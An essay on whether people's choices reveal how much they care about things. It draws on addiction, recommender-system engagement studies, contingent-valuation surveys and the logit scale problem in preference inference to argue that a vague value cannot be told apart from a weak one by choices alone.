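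The leafleter is a less convincing case than the father who missed the wedding. She might say that clean air matters far more to her than a day in the sun, and that the park is only more pleasant. If so, her behaviour is a good guide to what matters to her, though not to what she enjoys most. The father's case, unlike hers, doesn't depend on which account of importance is right, because he judged the wedding worth attending, kept wanting to go and was distraught when he couldn't.

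### The unwilling addict

An addict may act against an important preference every day for years. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt describes a man who hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but always gives in. The man wants both to take the drug and to refrain. Frankfurt calls him unwilling because he also wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. A "wanton" addict has the same two conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. If both men always take the drug, the difference between them doesn't help predict whether they will take it, even though the unwilling addict may care about little else.

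Many smokers are in a milder version of his position. According to *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a report by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. About 67.7 per cent of them wanted to quit and 53.3 per cent had tried in the past year, but only 8.8 per cent had recently succeeded. The figures for 2015 were similar, at 68.0, 55.4 and 7.4 per cent, according to the agency's earlier report *Quitting Smoking Among Adults*. Both measures of effort are undemanding. The National Cancer Institute counts stopping for a single day as an attempt, and having quit six to twelve months before the survey as success.

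By a rough estimate from the 2022 figures, wanting to quit smoking predicts fairly well who will try to quit, but poorly who will succeed. If we assume, generously, that everyone who tried or succeeded had wanted to quit, only about one in eight of those who wanted to quit succeeded. An observer who knew that a smoker wanted to quit should therefore still have put the odds at seven to one against success. Knowing who wanted to quit would have reduced the observer's uncertainty about who would succeed by about a twentieth of a bit per smoker. It would have reduced the uncertainty about who would try by nearly half a bit, or about nine times as much.

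In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) warn that some methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour treat every departure from the best choice as random noise. Someone using such a method may wrongly conclude that a smoker who tries and fails to quit truly prefers to smoke.

Frankfurt's case doesn't prove that the higher-order desire is always the important one. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and that something else would have to give it authority over the others. Some smokers probably say in surveys that they want to quit because they think they ought to want to. There is much better reason to treat the wish as important when the person keeps trying to act on it and is distressed at each relapse, as Frankfurt's addict presumably is.

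### A bowl of crisps

A preference can also predict behaviour well and matter little. A man may put on his left shoe first every morning and hardly mind if an injury forces him to start with the right. Quinn's man who turns on every radio he sees is an extreme case. Giving such preferences too much weight is usually harmless, but it does harm when they get in the way of something that matters more.

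In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps without noticing. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl. This could be right, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move the bowl, even though he will certainly eat the crisps if it stays.

Kleinberg and colleagues model this conflict for online platforms. They divide each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". The user sees a series of items, such as videos. After each item, system 1 takes the user straight on to the next with probability *p*. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. While system 2 is interested, it gets an average value *v* from each item, and it stays interested after each item with probability *q*. Each item also takes time that would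 be worth *W* if spent elsewhere.

A session therefore has two parts. System 2 is interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and gains *v* − *W* from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the two parts gives

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

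System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows the results for the invented values *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Average session (items) | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
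| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, but the user benefits twice as much in the second. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish them. In the last row the user has abruptly stopped visiting, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only *p* varies, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

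Content that is hard to stop watching isn't always bad, just as some guests really do want more crisps. If raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 also raised the value of each item from 1.5 to 1.9, the average benefit would rise from 2.5 to 3.5.

The model clearly explains how someone's behaviour could be easy to predict but a bad guide to what is good for them. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that system 2's preferences are the ones that matter, so the model can't show that they are. A guest who loves crisps and feels vaguely guilty about them would eat just as many, and his host might do him a favour by refilling the bowl. Telling the two guests apart would require knowing more about them than how much they eat.

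### What people click on and what they say they want

Twitter provided a large test of the host's policy. Its ranking algorithm predicted which tweets each user would reply to, share or linger on, and put those at the top. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users, who gave 1,730 responses. For each response, they collected the top ten tweets from the user's ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

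Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (by 0.18). The ranked tweets were also angrier (by 0.47) and left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had nevertheless found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

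Stated preferences and engagement diverged mainly over political tweets, and even there only modestly. For tweets in general, choosing them by predicted engagement did no worse than showing people the latest posts. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and the study recorded only their immediate reactions. More fundamentally, an answer of "yes", "no" or "indifferent" doesn't measure how much someone cares about seeing a tweet.

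Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by these answers. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but the reasons make users' stated preferences look less enlightened than that result alone might suggest. The selection became less partisan almost entirely because users turned down tweets from the other political side. It became less hostile because they turned down attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents stayed about as common. Some of the bias towards their own side seems to have been deliberate, though with more tweets to choose from, users might have welcomed civil ones from their opponents.

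(X, as Twitter is now called, has since been the subject of a similar study. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users, and attribute the feed's misalignment with their professed values to tensions in engagement itself.)

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would be better off with what they say they want, which Milli and colleagues had not done. They first asked 898 people how much they would actually want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models on the answers to predict both kinds of preference for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42. In the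 main experiment, 6,488 new participants each received one recommendation, which was either the article they were predicted to actually most want to read, the one they were predicted to ideally most want to read, or a random one.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations would have differed. They could accept the recommended article or take a random one from the ten. Whatever they chose, they then had to read the recommended article and rate it on seven-point scales.

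| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A service that chose recommendations by predicted clicks would have given people the articles in the first column. They would have enjoyed these more but felt less well off for reading them. They would also have been willing to pay less for the service, since people given ideal recommendations were willing to pay about a fifth more per month. This is better evidence than the Twitter study provides that a service can predict people's behaviour easily and still serve them badly.

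Which recommendation was better for readers still depends on what makes a preference important. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. If people benefit from what genuinely appeals to them, as Heathwood holds, the scandal may have done them more good. On Tiberius's theory, the finance tips probably served their values better. The readers said they were better off, but this doesn't settle the question, because people may feel better off after reading financial advice simply because it is meant to help them. Khambatta and colleagues didn't track whether the readers saved any money.

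### The case for going by what people choose

Someone who thinks that behaviour should guide welfare has a good reply to these studies. Unlike a statement, a choice at least makes people give something up. People also like to describe themselves as the sort of person who reads about personal finance, and Lyngs and colleagues point out that what people say they want depends on when and how someone asks. Outsiders who overrule choices also need some way to decide which ones to overrule. A fictional technology executive in the same paper reasonably asks his colleagues who they are to decide which of a user's conflicting desires should prevail.

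In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015), the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester accept that people choose inconsistently. They take the ranking of options that best fits a person's choices as the guide to that person's welfare. They measure fit with the swaps index, which counts, for each choice, how many of the available options the ranking places above the one the person picked. Each of these options counts as one swap, and the best ranking is the one that needs the fewest swaps across all the choices.

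Suppose a canteen offers pie, soup and salad every day for ten days. A woman has pie six times, soup three times and salad once. The three dishes can be ranked in six ways.

| Ranking, best first | Swaps for pie (6 days) | Swaps for soup (3 days) | Swaps for salad (1 day) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pie, soup, salad | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Pie, salad, soup | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Soup, pie, salad | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
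| Salad, pie, soup | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Soup, salad, pie | 12 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Salad, soup, pie | 12 | 3 | 0 | 15 |

The ranking that puts pie first and salad last fits best, with half a swap per day. A simpler method that counted only the choices a ranking fails to explain would rate the first two rankings equally, since each leaves four lunches unexplained. The swaps index separates them because it also measures how far down the ranking each unexplained choice was.

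If the woman says that she prefers salad to soup and soup to pie, her stated ranking does worst of all. Apesteguia and Ballester's method doesn't require her statement, or anyone's opinion about what she should eat. They also show that, for several standard models of how people make mistakes, enough choices will reveal a person's true ranking. A defender of this approach could therefore reject the third premise, arguing that a preference that keeps losing to others when a person chooses was never as important as that person claimed.

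Defenders can also accept much of what the unwilling addict and the regretful user seem to show. Throwing away cigarettes and deleting an app are choices too. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user who quits entirely acts on system 2's preferences. Observers who ignore people's attempts to restrain themselves leave out part of the behaviour, and including it may reveal the important preference.

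This seems right, but the result depends heavily on which choices the observer counts and how they describe them. Consider a smoker who tries to abstain every day for a year and manages it on 12 days. Ranking smoking above abstaining takes 12 swaps, and the reverse takes 353. The swaps index therefore implies that smoking is better for him, and that his mistakes were the 12 days when he didn't smoke. Someone could object that he wants to have quit for good, which he can't choose on any single day. But the record of daily choices doesn't show that this is the right way to describe his options, so an observer also has to know something about what he is trying to do.

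The method recovers a person's true ranking only if they choose better options more often than worse ones. That is reasonable to assume for everyday choices such as lunch, but for addicts it assumes the answer to the question in dispute, which is whether what they do most often is what they most want.

### Huckleberry Finn

Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has become the standard example for siding with what a person does over what he says he wants, the reverse of the cases of the addict and the crisp-eater. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a runaway is theft, and he feels so guilty that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men looking for runaways ask him whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, finds he can't, and says the man is white.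 He blames himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

Jonathan Bennett discusses the episode in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All the arguments Huck can think of favour giving Jim up, and he has only his feelings to set against them. Bennett thinks Huck was right to follow his feelings, but doesn't credit him with any reasons for doing so.

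Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She argues that spending time with Jim leads Huck to see him as a person much like himself, although Huck never puts this into words. When he can't bring himself to betray Jim, he is responding to Jim's personhood, which is what would make the betrayal wrong. On her view, Huck acts well and for good reasons, even though he sincerely believes he is acting badly.

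Huck's stated principles suggested that he would turn Jim in, so an observer would have had a better chance of predicting the lie by noticing how much he had come to care about Jim. The same concern explains why Huck later tears up the letter he has written to tell Jim's owner where Jim is. He does this believing that he will go to hell for it, which is very strong evidence that Jim matters to him. Here Huck's concern for Jim predicts his behaviour better than the principle he professes, and it is also the more important of the two.

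The example appeals partly because Huck's concern for Jim is so much better than his principles, but that isn't what makes the concern important to him. A boy with kind principles and a cruel streak might break his principles just as reliably as Huck does, and his cruelty might matter to him a great deal or hardly at all.

A preference can be more or less important than its predictive success suggests, but this is no general reason to trust what people profess over what they do. Asking what someone is willing to give up doesn't help much either, since smokers also give up a lot for cigarettes. What people do after they have acted is more informative. The smoker who wants to quit regrets his last cigarette and tries again. After tearing up the letter, Huck stops trying to reform and sets about getting Jim out of captivity.

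## Values held dearly but fuzzily

For his own example of an important preference that predicts behaviour poorly, Steiner imagines a value that he holds dearly but is "still a bit fuzzy on", and contrasts it with trivial exchanges in which he is fairly rational. A smoker who wants to quit, by contrast, knows exactly what he wants, even if he never manages it. Steiner doesn't say what the value is or what is fuzzy about it. Someone may be unsure what a value requires, how much of something else to give up for it, or how to achieve it, or may only be starting to understand it. All of these make the person harder to predict, but in different ways and to different extents.

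### Vague content

Suppose a former pupil asks a retired teacher for a reference. He badly needs the job, but she doubts he would be good at it. She wants to do right but doesn't know whether that means being loyal or candid. An observer who knows this can predict that she won't write the letter carelessly, and that she will probably lose sleep, ask her friends and go through several drafts. But the observer can't predict what she will write, because wanting to do right doesn't favour a warm letter over a frank one until she decides what doing right involves.

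She might have written the frank letter if she had read an essay on honesty that morning, and the warm one if she had read an essay on friendship. By Steiner's test, her preference for one letter over the other is therefore incompetent. But she formed that preference on the day, and she would have wanted to do right whichever essay she read. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* holds that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which would allow a stable value to produce an unstable preference.

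This reasoning could easily excuse too much. A man who says he wants to do right, but always decides that the right thing is whatever suits him, may not have much of a value at all. The teacher differs from him in how much trouble she takes over the letter.

### Unsettled trade-offs

Someone can also understand two values well and not know how much of one to give up for the other. Suppose a speech therapist wants to live near her frail mother and also wants to work with deaf children. One job is in her mother's town and another is at a school for deaf children 300 miles away, and she can't say which she prefers. If an extra £500 a year on either salary doesn't settle it, she isn't merely indifferent between the jobs, since that should be enough to decide it for someone who is.

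Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this resistance to small improvements as the mark of incommensurable options, where neither is better and they aren't equally good. Ruth Chang agrees, but argues that people can still compare such options, and calls them "on a par". For an observer, it matters more whether the therapist's hesitation will end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three possibilities. She may already have a complete ranking that reflection would uncover. She may be able to settle the matter in several ways, with nothing yet determining which. Or nothing may settle it, as when someone can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A friend who knows her very well could predict her decision before she makes it only in the first case.

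Even so, her two values may predict a great deal. Suppose she has 16 job offers, and the other 14 are far from her mother and have nothing to do with deaf children. An observer who knows nothing about her faces four bits of uncertainty. One who knows both values can narrow the offers to two, which leaves one bit. Knowing her values therefore removes three of the four bits, even if the observer has no idea which of the two offers she will choose. Unsettled trade-offs make people unpredictable only where their values conflict, and people are likely to remember those choices as the hard ones.

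The order in which people consider things can also affect how they rank them. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, asked 100 visitors to a San Francisco science museum to rate the importance of two problems, damage to coral reefs from cyanide fishing and a rise in a bone-marrow cancer among the elderly. Each visitor rated one problem first and then, after considering both, the other. The reefs scored higher among first ratings (3.78 against 3.24), but the cancer scored higher among second ratings (4.26 against 3.62). Kahneman and his colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that people judge a problem on its own against others of its kind, so the reefs seem a serious ecological problem while the cancer seems a minor threat to public health, and that seeing both reminds people that they put human health first. They call these tests preliminary,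 but if their explanation is right, many of the visitors had a settled priority that they didn't apply until something prompted them to.

### Unknown means

In a later post in his sequence, Steiner writes that even though he has competent preferences about winning, the chess champion Garry Kasparov could propose a plan that Steiner couldn't properly evaluate. Similarly, he explains, someone could study an AI system's plan and still not know whether it respected their preferences.

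As Steiner describes it, then, not knowing the means makes a player's preference between plans incompetent, but not his preference for winning. A weak player choosing between two of Kasparov's plans might pick the one that looked more aggressive, or the one he heard about last. But he will reliably take an undefended queen and avoid an obvious checkmate, and he will drop a plan at once if Kasparov tells him it loses. An observer who models him as wanting to win, and knows how little he understands, can predict all of this.

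His readiness to drop the plan helps to distinguish someone who doesn't know how to get what they want from someone who hasn't settled a trade-off. The speech therapist may already know everything relevant about both jobs, in which case more information won't help her. A patient who badly wants to walk again may also waver between two operations she doesn't understand, agreeing with whichever surgeon spoke last. But if she learned that one operation worked twice as often and was no more dangerous, she would probably choose it without hesitation. Her wavering is therefore very weak evidence of how much she wants to walk.

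### Learning to value something

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who believes there is something in classical music worth loving, but can't yet hear it or say what it is. She may have to promise herself a treat to get through a symphony. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning they rest partly on things that appeal to her now and partly on a value she expects to grasp better later.

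A record of what the student plays at home would suggest that she doesn't care for classical music and will soon drop the class. Knowing about her aspiration would help an observer predict that she will keep attending, and perhaps that she will be buying concert tickets in ten years. But it wouldn't help much in predicting what she listens to tonight, and it gives only a rough idea of what she will come to like, since neither she nor the observer knows what she will find in the music.

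Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which people pursue something whose value they think they already understand, such as status. If the student just wants to be a cultured person, and would be satisfied with passing for a music lover, her aim is clear but she is only ambitious. An aspirant who learned to talk well about Brahms but felt nothing when she heard his music would think she had missed the point.

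It is hard to say how important the student's preference is. The music hardly appeals to her yet, so on Heathwood's account her preference should count for little now. Asking how much she would mind losing the music doesn't help either, because she doesn't know what she would be losing and might feel only relief if she gave up.

### A survey about birds

The best-known evidence on fuzzy values comes from a legal dispute. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages on behalf of people who would never visit the coast but cared what happened to it. Carson (2012) explains in *Contingent Valuation* that people may be willing to give something up to protect a wilderness that perhaps nobody will visit, and that their purchases generally don't reveal this. Economists therefore ask them in surveys what they would pay, a method called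 contingent valuation.

Exxon funded research into whether contingent valuation works. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, collected 1,205 questionnaires from adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. They described migrating waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil, and asked respondents how much they would pay for rules requiring covers over the ponds. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many deaths the covers would prevent each year (2,000, 20,000 or 200,000).

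The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. After cleaning the data and adjusting for differences between respondents, Desvousges and colleagues estimated averages of $59, $59 and $71 with one statistical model and $81, $80 and $123 with another. They concluded that the number of birds made no reliable difference, but their samples were too small to rule out a modest one. In the first model, the $12 gap between the smallest and largest numbers of birds has a standard error of about $15, so respondents might have been willing to pay some 70 per cent more for the largest. The data clearly rule out anything close to the $5,900 they would have paid for it if payments had risen in proportion to the number of birds.

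The same researchers asked 1,607 other people about oil spills. Those who had to name a sum offered an average of $144 to reduce the effects of small spills, but only $95 to reduce the effects of all spills. The answers also depended heavily on the form of the question. Of those asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34 per cent said yes, but only 3 per cent of those who named their own sum offered that much. Steiner gives this sensitivity to wording as a sign of an incompetent preference.

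Other surveys have found a similar pattern. The table uses figures that Kahneman and colleagues collected. Its last column estimates how much more people would pay each time the quantity doubled, assuming a constant rate. If payment were proportional to quantity, the increase would be 100 per cent.

| What people would pay for | Increase in quantity | Increase in payment | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
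| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100 times | 10% | 1% |
| Protecting wilderness areas | 57 times | 28% | 4% |
| Preventing road injuries | 3 times | 29% | 17% |
| Reducing the risk from chlorinated water | 600 times | 300% | 16% |

### A value expressed badly, or none at all

Some economists concluded that people have no preference of the kind these surveys try to measure. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued this in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994), suggesting that people may name a sum because it feels good to support a cause. Diamond also proposed testing whether what someone would pay for two things together equals what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second once they had the first, with a small allowance for having less money left. If the average answers about birds came from one person, the first 2,000 birds would be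 worth 4 cents each to her, and the other 198,000 would be worth about a thousandth of that each.

Someone could hold such values consistently if she cared about the survival of the species and not about individual birds. She might think all three numbers too small to matter much, and pay about the same small sum for any of them. But if respondents reasoned this way, those who thought the covers would make no significant difference to the waterfowl population should have offered less than the others. In Desvousges and colleagues' models, they didn't reliably do so.

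Kahneman and colleagues argue that the answers express attitudes, meaning how far people favour or dislike something. On their account, someone who reads about the ponds probably imagines a single exhausted bird, its feathers black with oil, and names a sum that reflects how upsetting the image is. Since the image is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, the sum hardly changes. They treat any such response as the sum of three parts,

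X = A + S + e,

where A is the feeling that all expressions of the attitude share, S is specific to the type of question and e is error.

If A is the largest part, different questions should put issues in roughly the same order. Kahneman and Ritov tested this on 1,441 museum visitors and 37 public issues. Each visitor answered only one of four types of question: what they would pay, whether they supported the policy, how important the problem was, or how satisfying it would be to contribute. The correlations between the four rankings were 0.76 to 0.87, nearly as high as the reliability of each question (0.85 to 0.90). The dollar answers were therefore a reasonable guide to which causes the group cared about most. But the correlations are between group averages, and Kahneman and colleagues warn that individuals needn't show the same pattern.

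People are also more sensitive to quantity when they can compare several quantities. In another experiment, Kahneman and Ritov told people how far the populations of various animals had fallen, and asked how much of a $40 donation they would spend on restoring each one. People allocated more for larger declines. But a larger decline added about the same amount whether the animal was popular or not, so people were treating the numbers as a separate consideration from how much they liked the species. Someone who valued each animal saved should add more for the animals they liked better.

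Defenders of contingent valuation put more of the blame on the surveys. According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, practitioners freely admit that surveys can produce answers that ignore quantity, and the dispute is over whether this is bound to happen. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, sympathises with the complaint that it was too demanding. In a foreword to the 2010 edition, he points out that shoppers see the alternatives side by side, whereas each of his respondents saw one number with nothing to compare it to. He reports that researchers had since moved towards surveys that show people several options. These tend to find more sensitivity to quantity, he says, though they may exaggerate even more how much people would really pay. He still thought it hard to establish whether contingent valuation answers respond to quantity.

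Several of those involved had worked for one side or the other. The preface to the bird study includes thanks to researchers working for Exxon, among them Hausman and David Schkade, one of Kahneman's co-authors. Richard Carson worked on the survey that Alaska commissioned. Boyle says Exxon put no pressure on his team.

The answers seem to express at least some value. In the first of the bird study's models, people who thought that any waterfowl death was a serious problem would pay about $40 to $60 more than others, and people who had hunted waterfowl would pay about $40 to $110 more. The models explained little of the variation between people, and some respondents may have had no view before the survey. But the answers depended partly on whether people cared about waterfowl, although they hardly depended on how many birds would be saved. We would expect this if many people had a real concern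 but no settled price for it.

### Values people refuse to trade

People can also be insensitive to quantity on principle. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people say they won't trade for anything, especially money. For example, some people hold that nobody should destroy a natural forest if species will die out as a result, however great the benefit. People with a protected value often said the amount of damage made no difference to how wrong the act was. They also tended to be angry at the thought of the act.

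Someone may regard the number of birds as irrelevant because she thinks companies shouldn't leave open ponds of oil where birds land. She would then name the same sum for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, or refuse to name one. Her answer would look the same as that of someone who had pictured one oily bird or had hardly thought about the question.

A protected value can predict behaviour well. If a man will never sell his family's land, an observer can predict his answer to every offer without knowing the price. His value becomes fuzzy when it conflicts with something else he refuses to trade, such as his daughter's health. If she needed an operation that he could pay for only by selling the land, his past refusals would not help the observer predict whether he would sell.

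People can also call a value absolute in a questionnaire without having to act on it. Parents who say that no benefit could justify risking a child's life still drive their children to birthday parties. They have probably never thought of the drive as accepting a risk in exchange for a benefit, and follow a more complicated rule than the one they would state. Their driving doesn't show that they care less about their children than they claim.

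### Importance and certainty

Psychologists who study attitudes have measured how much people care about an attitude separately from how sure they are of it. If the two were the same thing, they should correlate with the same behaviour. Penny Visser, Jon Krosnick and Joseph Simmons tested this in *Distinguishing the cognitive and behavioral consequences of attitude importance and certainty* (2003), and found that they often didn't. People who considered an issue important were more likely to look for information that would help them apply their attitude to a later judgement, and more likely to vote. Certainty wasn't related to either of these but, unlike importance, it was related to whether people found more than one political candidate acceptable.

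These are correlations, and they come from attitudes to political issues, which may not resemble a value such as wanting to be a good daughter. But they support Steiner's suggestion that someone can care a great deal about something they are unsure of. They also suggest that an observer judging how much someone cares should pay attention to what that person tries to find out.

### Whether vagueness shows shallow concern

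A sceptic may still think that people get clear about whatever they really care about. A father whose son has a nut allergy soon learns to read labels. If a woman says she has cared deeply about the oceans for twenty years but can't name a single threat to them, she probably doesn't care very much.

The sceptic is right about these two people, because both could easily have found out what they needed to know. But clarity about trade-offs seems to come mainly from practice. In his foreword to the bird study, Boyle describes a 1987 experiment in which what people said they would pay for strawberries didn't differ significantly from what buyers paid in cash. Presumably this was because they often bought strawberries, not because they cared more about strawberries than wildlife. Practice probably also explains why Steiner finds himself fairly rational in trivial exchanges. Few people have ever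 had to decide what a wild bird is worth to them, so they have no settled price for one.

Stable rates of exchange and answers that stay the same when the wording changes are therefore evidence that someone's preferences are clear, but they are not good evidence of how much the person cares. Better evidence of that is what holds their attention, how distressed they are when they lose something or see it damaged, and how much effort they make to understand it. In the bird survey, respondents who had read or heard more about migrating waterfowl in the previous six months tended to offer more, although the effect was too small to be reliable in the 2,000-bird version.

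Mock jurors can also largely agree on which companies behaved worst without sharing an idea of how many dollars a given degree of outrage is worth. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 899 adults judged companies whose products had injured someone. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, some rated how severely to punish it, and others set damages in dollars. The outrage and punishment ratings ranked the cases very consistently, while the dollar amounts varied much more. The size of the company strongly affected the damages but not the outrage.

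Signs of concern can mislead as well. A woman who fears that she has inherited a fatal disease may put off the test for years and refuse to read about it because the result matters so much to her. To anyone who doesn't know what she is afraid of, this looks like indifference. But if she also changes the subject whenever someone mentions the disease, and can't sleep the night before a check-up, it would be a mistake to conclude that she doesn't care.

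## Why choices alone cannot tell a vague value from a weak one

Vagueness, like fear, can hide how much someone cares. In the model that economists and AI researchers most often use to infer preferences from choices, a strong preference that someone acts on erratically is indistinguishable from a weak one.

### Strength and consistency

The model assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them but make mistakes, and that they make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. If one of two options is better for someone by an amount *d*, the chance that they take it is

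1/(1 + exp(−*b* × *d*)),

where *b* is the consistency of their choices. At *b* = 0 they choose at random, and as *b* grows they come closer to always taking the better option. As Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out someone's goals from their behaviour, assumes that the person is either rational or "noisily rational", as in this model.

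Suppose a woman slightly prefers a window seat on the bus to work. The window seat is better for her by 0.5 on a scale of how much things matter to her, and the choice doesn't confuse her, so *b* is 4. She also badly wants to do right by her teenage son. Whenever he gets into trouble, she has to decide whether to step in or let him sort it out. By her own standards, letting him sort it out is better by 10 on the same scale, but she finds this so hard to see at the time that *b* is only 0.05. Her neighbour also has a son, but only mildly prefers to let him sort out his own trouble.

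| Preference | *d* | *b* | *b* × *d* | How often she follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's, for a window seat | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| The woman's, for letting her son sort things out | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 62% |
| The neighbour's, for letting her son sort things out | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |

The choices reveal only the product *b* × *d*. An observer who assumes that *b* is 1 throughout will read the strengths of the woman's two preferences as 2 and 0.5. He will conclude that the window seat matters four times as much to her as how she treats her son, when it matters a twentieth as much. He will also conclude that she and her neighbour care equally. Watching for longer won't help him. After ten thousand occasions he would know the 62 per cent very precisely, and therefore the product, but he would still have no idea how much of it was strength and how much was consistency. (The bits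 measure has the same bias, since the preference for a window seat saves about eleven times as many bits per choice.)

The example assumes that both preferences lie on one scale, so that "twenty times as much" means something. This assumption is fairly natural for one person, who could in principle trade one thing for the other, but much harder to defend when comparing the woman with her neighbour. The example also assumes that *d* has a definite value. That suits someone who doesn't know how to get what she wants, like the patient wavering between two operations. It suits the speech therapist less well, because there may be no fact about which job is better for her. If she faced such choices repeatedly and chose each option half the time, the model would give a product of zero, which an observer would wrongly read as indifference.

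### Attempts to separate the two

Econometricians know this as the scale problem. Swait and Louviere (1993) warned market researchers in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* that the unit in which a multinomial logit model measures value depends on how noisy the choices are. Two groups of shoppers with identical tastes will therefore appear to differ in how strong their tastes are if one group chooses more erratically. Swait and Louviere proposed a test that allows for differences in noise when researchers compare data from different sources.

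Researchers often say that they set *b* to 1 as a convention. Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this just means they can estimate only the product. The product is enough to answer many questions. If a commuter's choices give a weight of −0.1 to each minute of travel and −0.5 to each pound of the fare, she would pay 20p to save a minute. Someone with the same tastes and half the consistency would show weights of −0.05 and −0.25, and would also pay 20p. Consistency cancels out when one weight is divided by the other, because the commuter trades time against money in the same choices. The window seat and the son aren't traded against each other in the same choices, so the observer can't compare them in this way.

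Some researchers have tried to estimate consistency separately from taste. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* develops the idea that much apparent variation in taste arises because some consumers choose more randomly than others, and tests models based on it on ten data sets. Hess and Rose agree that people probably differ in consistency, but argue that these models fit better only because they allow more flexible patterns of taste. They accept that researchers might separate consistency from taste if they had some other measurement of the same people in addition to their choices.

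The same person can also be more consistent in some choices than in others, as in the example. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) discusses models in which choices are more random when the options are harder to compare. In some of these models, difficulty behaves like distance, so if a person finds it easy to compare A with B and B with C, then A and C can't be arbitrarily hard to compare. If these models are right, an observer who knows how someone handles easy comparisons can put some limit on the noise in a hard one. But that limit still doesn't fix the scale, because multiplying every difference in value and every difficulty by ten wouldn't change any of the choices.

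### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

The product *b* × *d* also stays the same if both numbers change sign. With *b* = −0.05 and *d* = −10, the woman thinks stepping in is much better, but tends slightly to do whatever she thinks is worse. She would still leave her son to it 62 per cent of the time. Nobody would believe this about her, but it is hard to say what in her behaviour rules it out.

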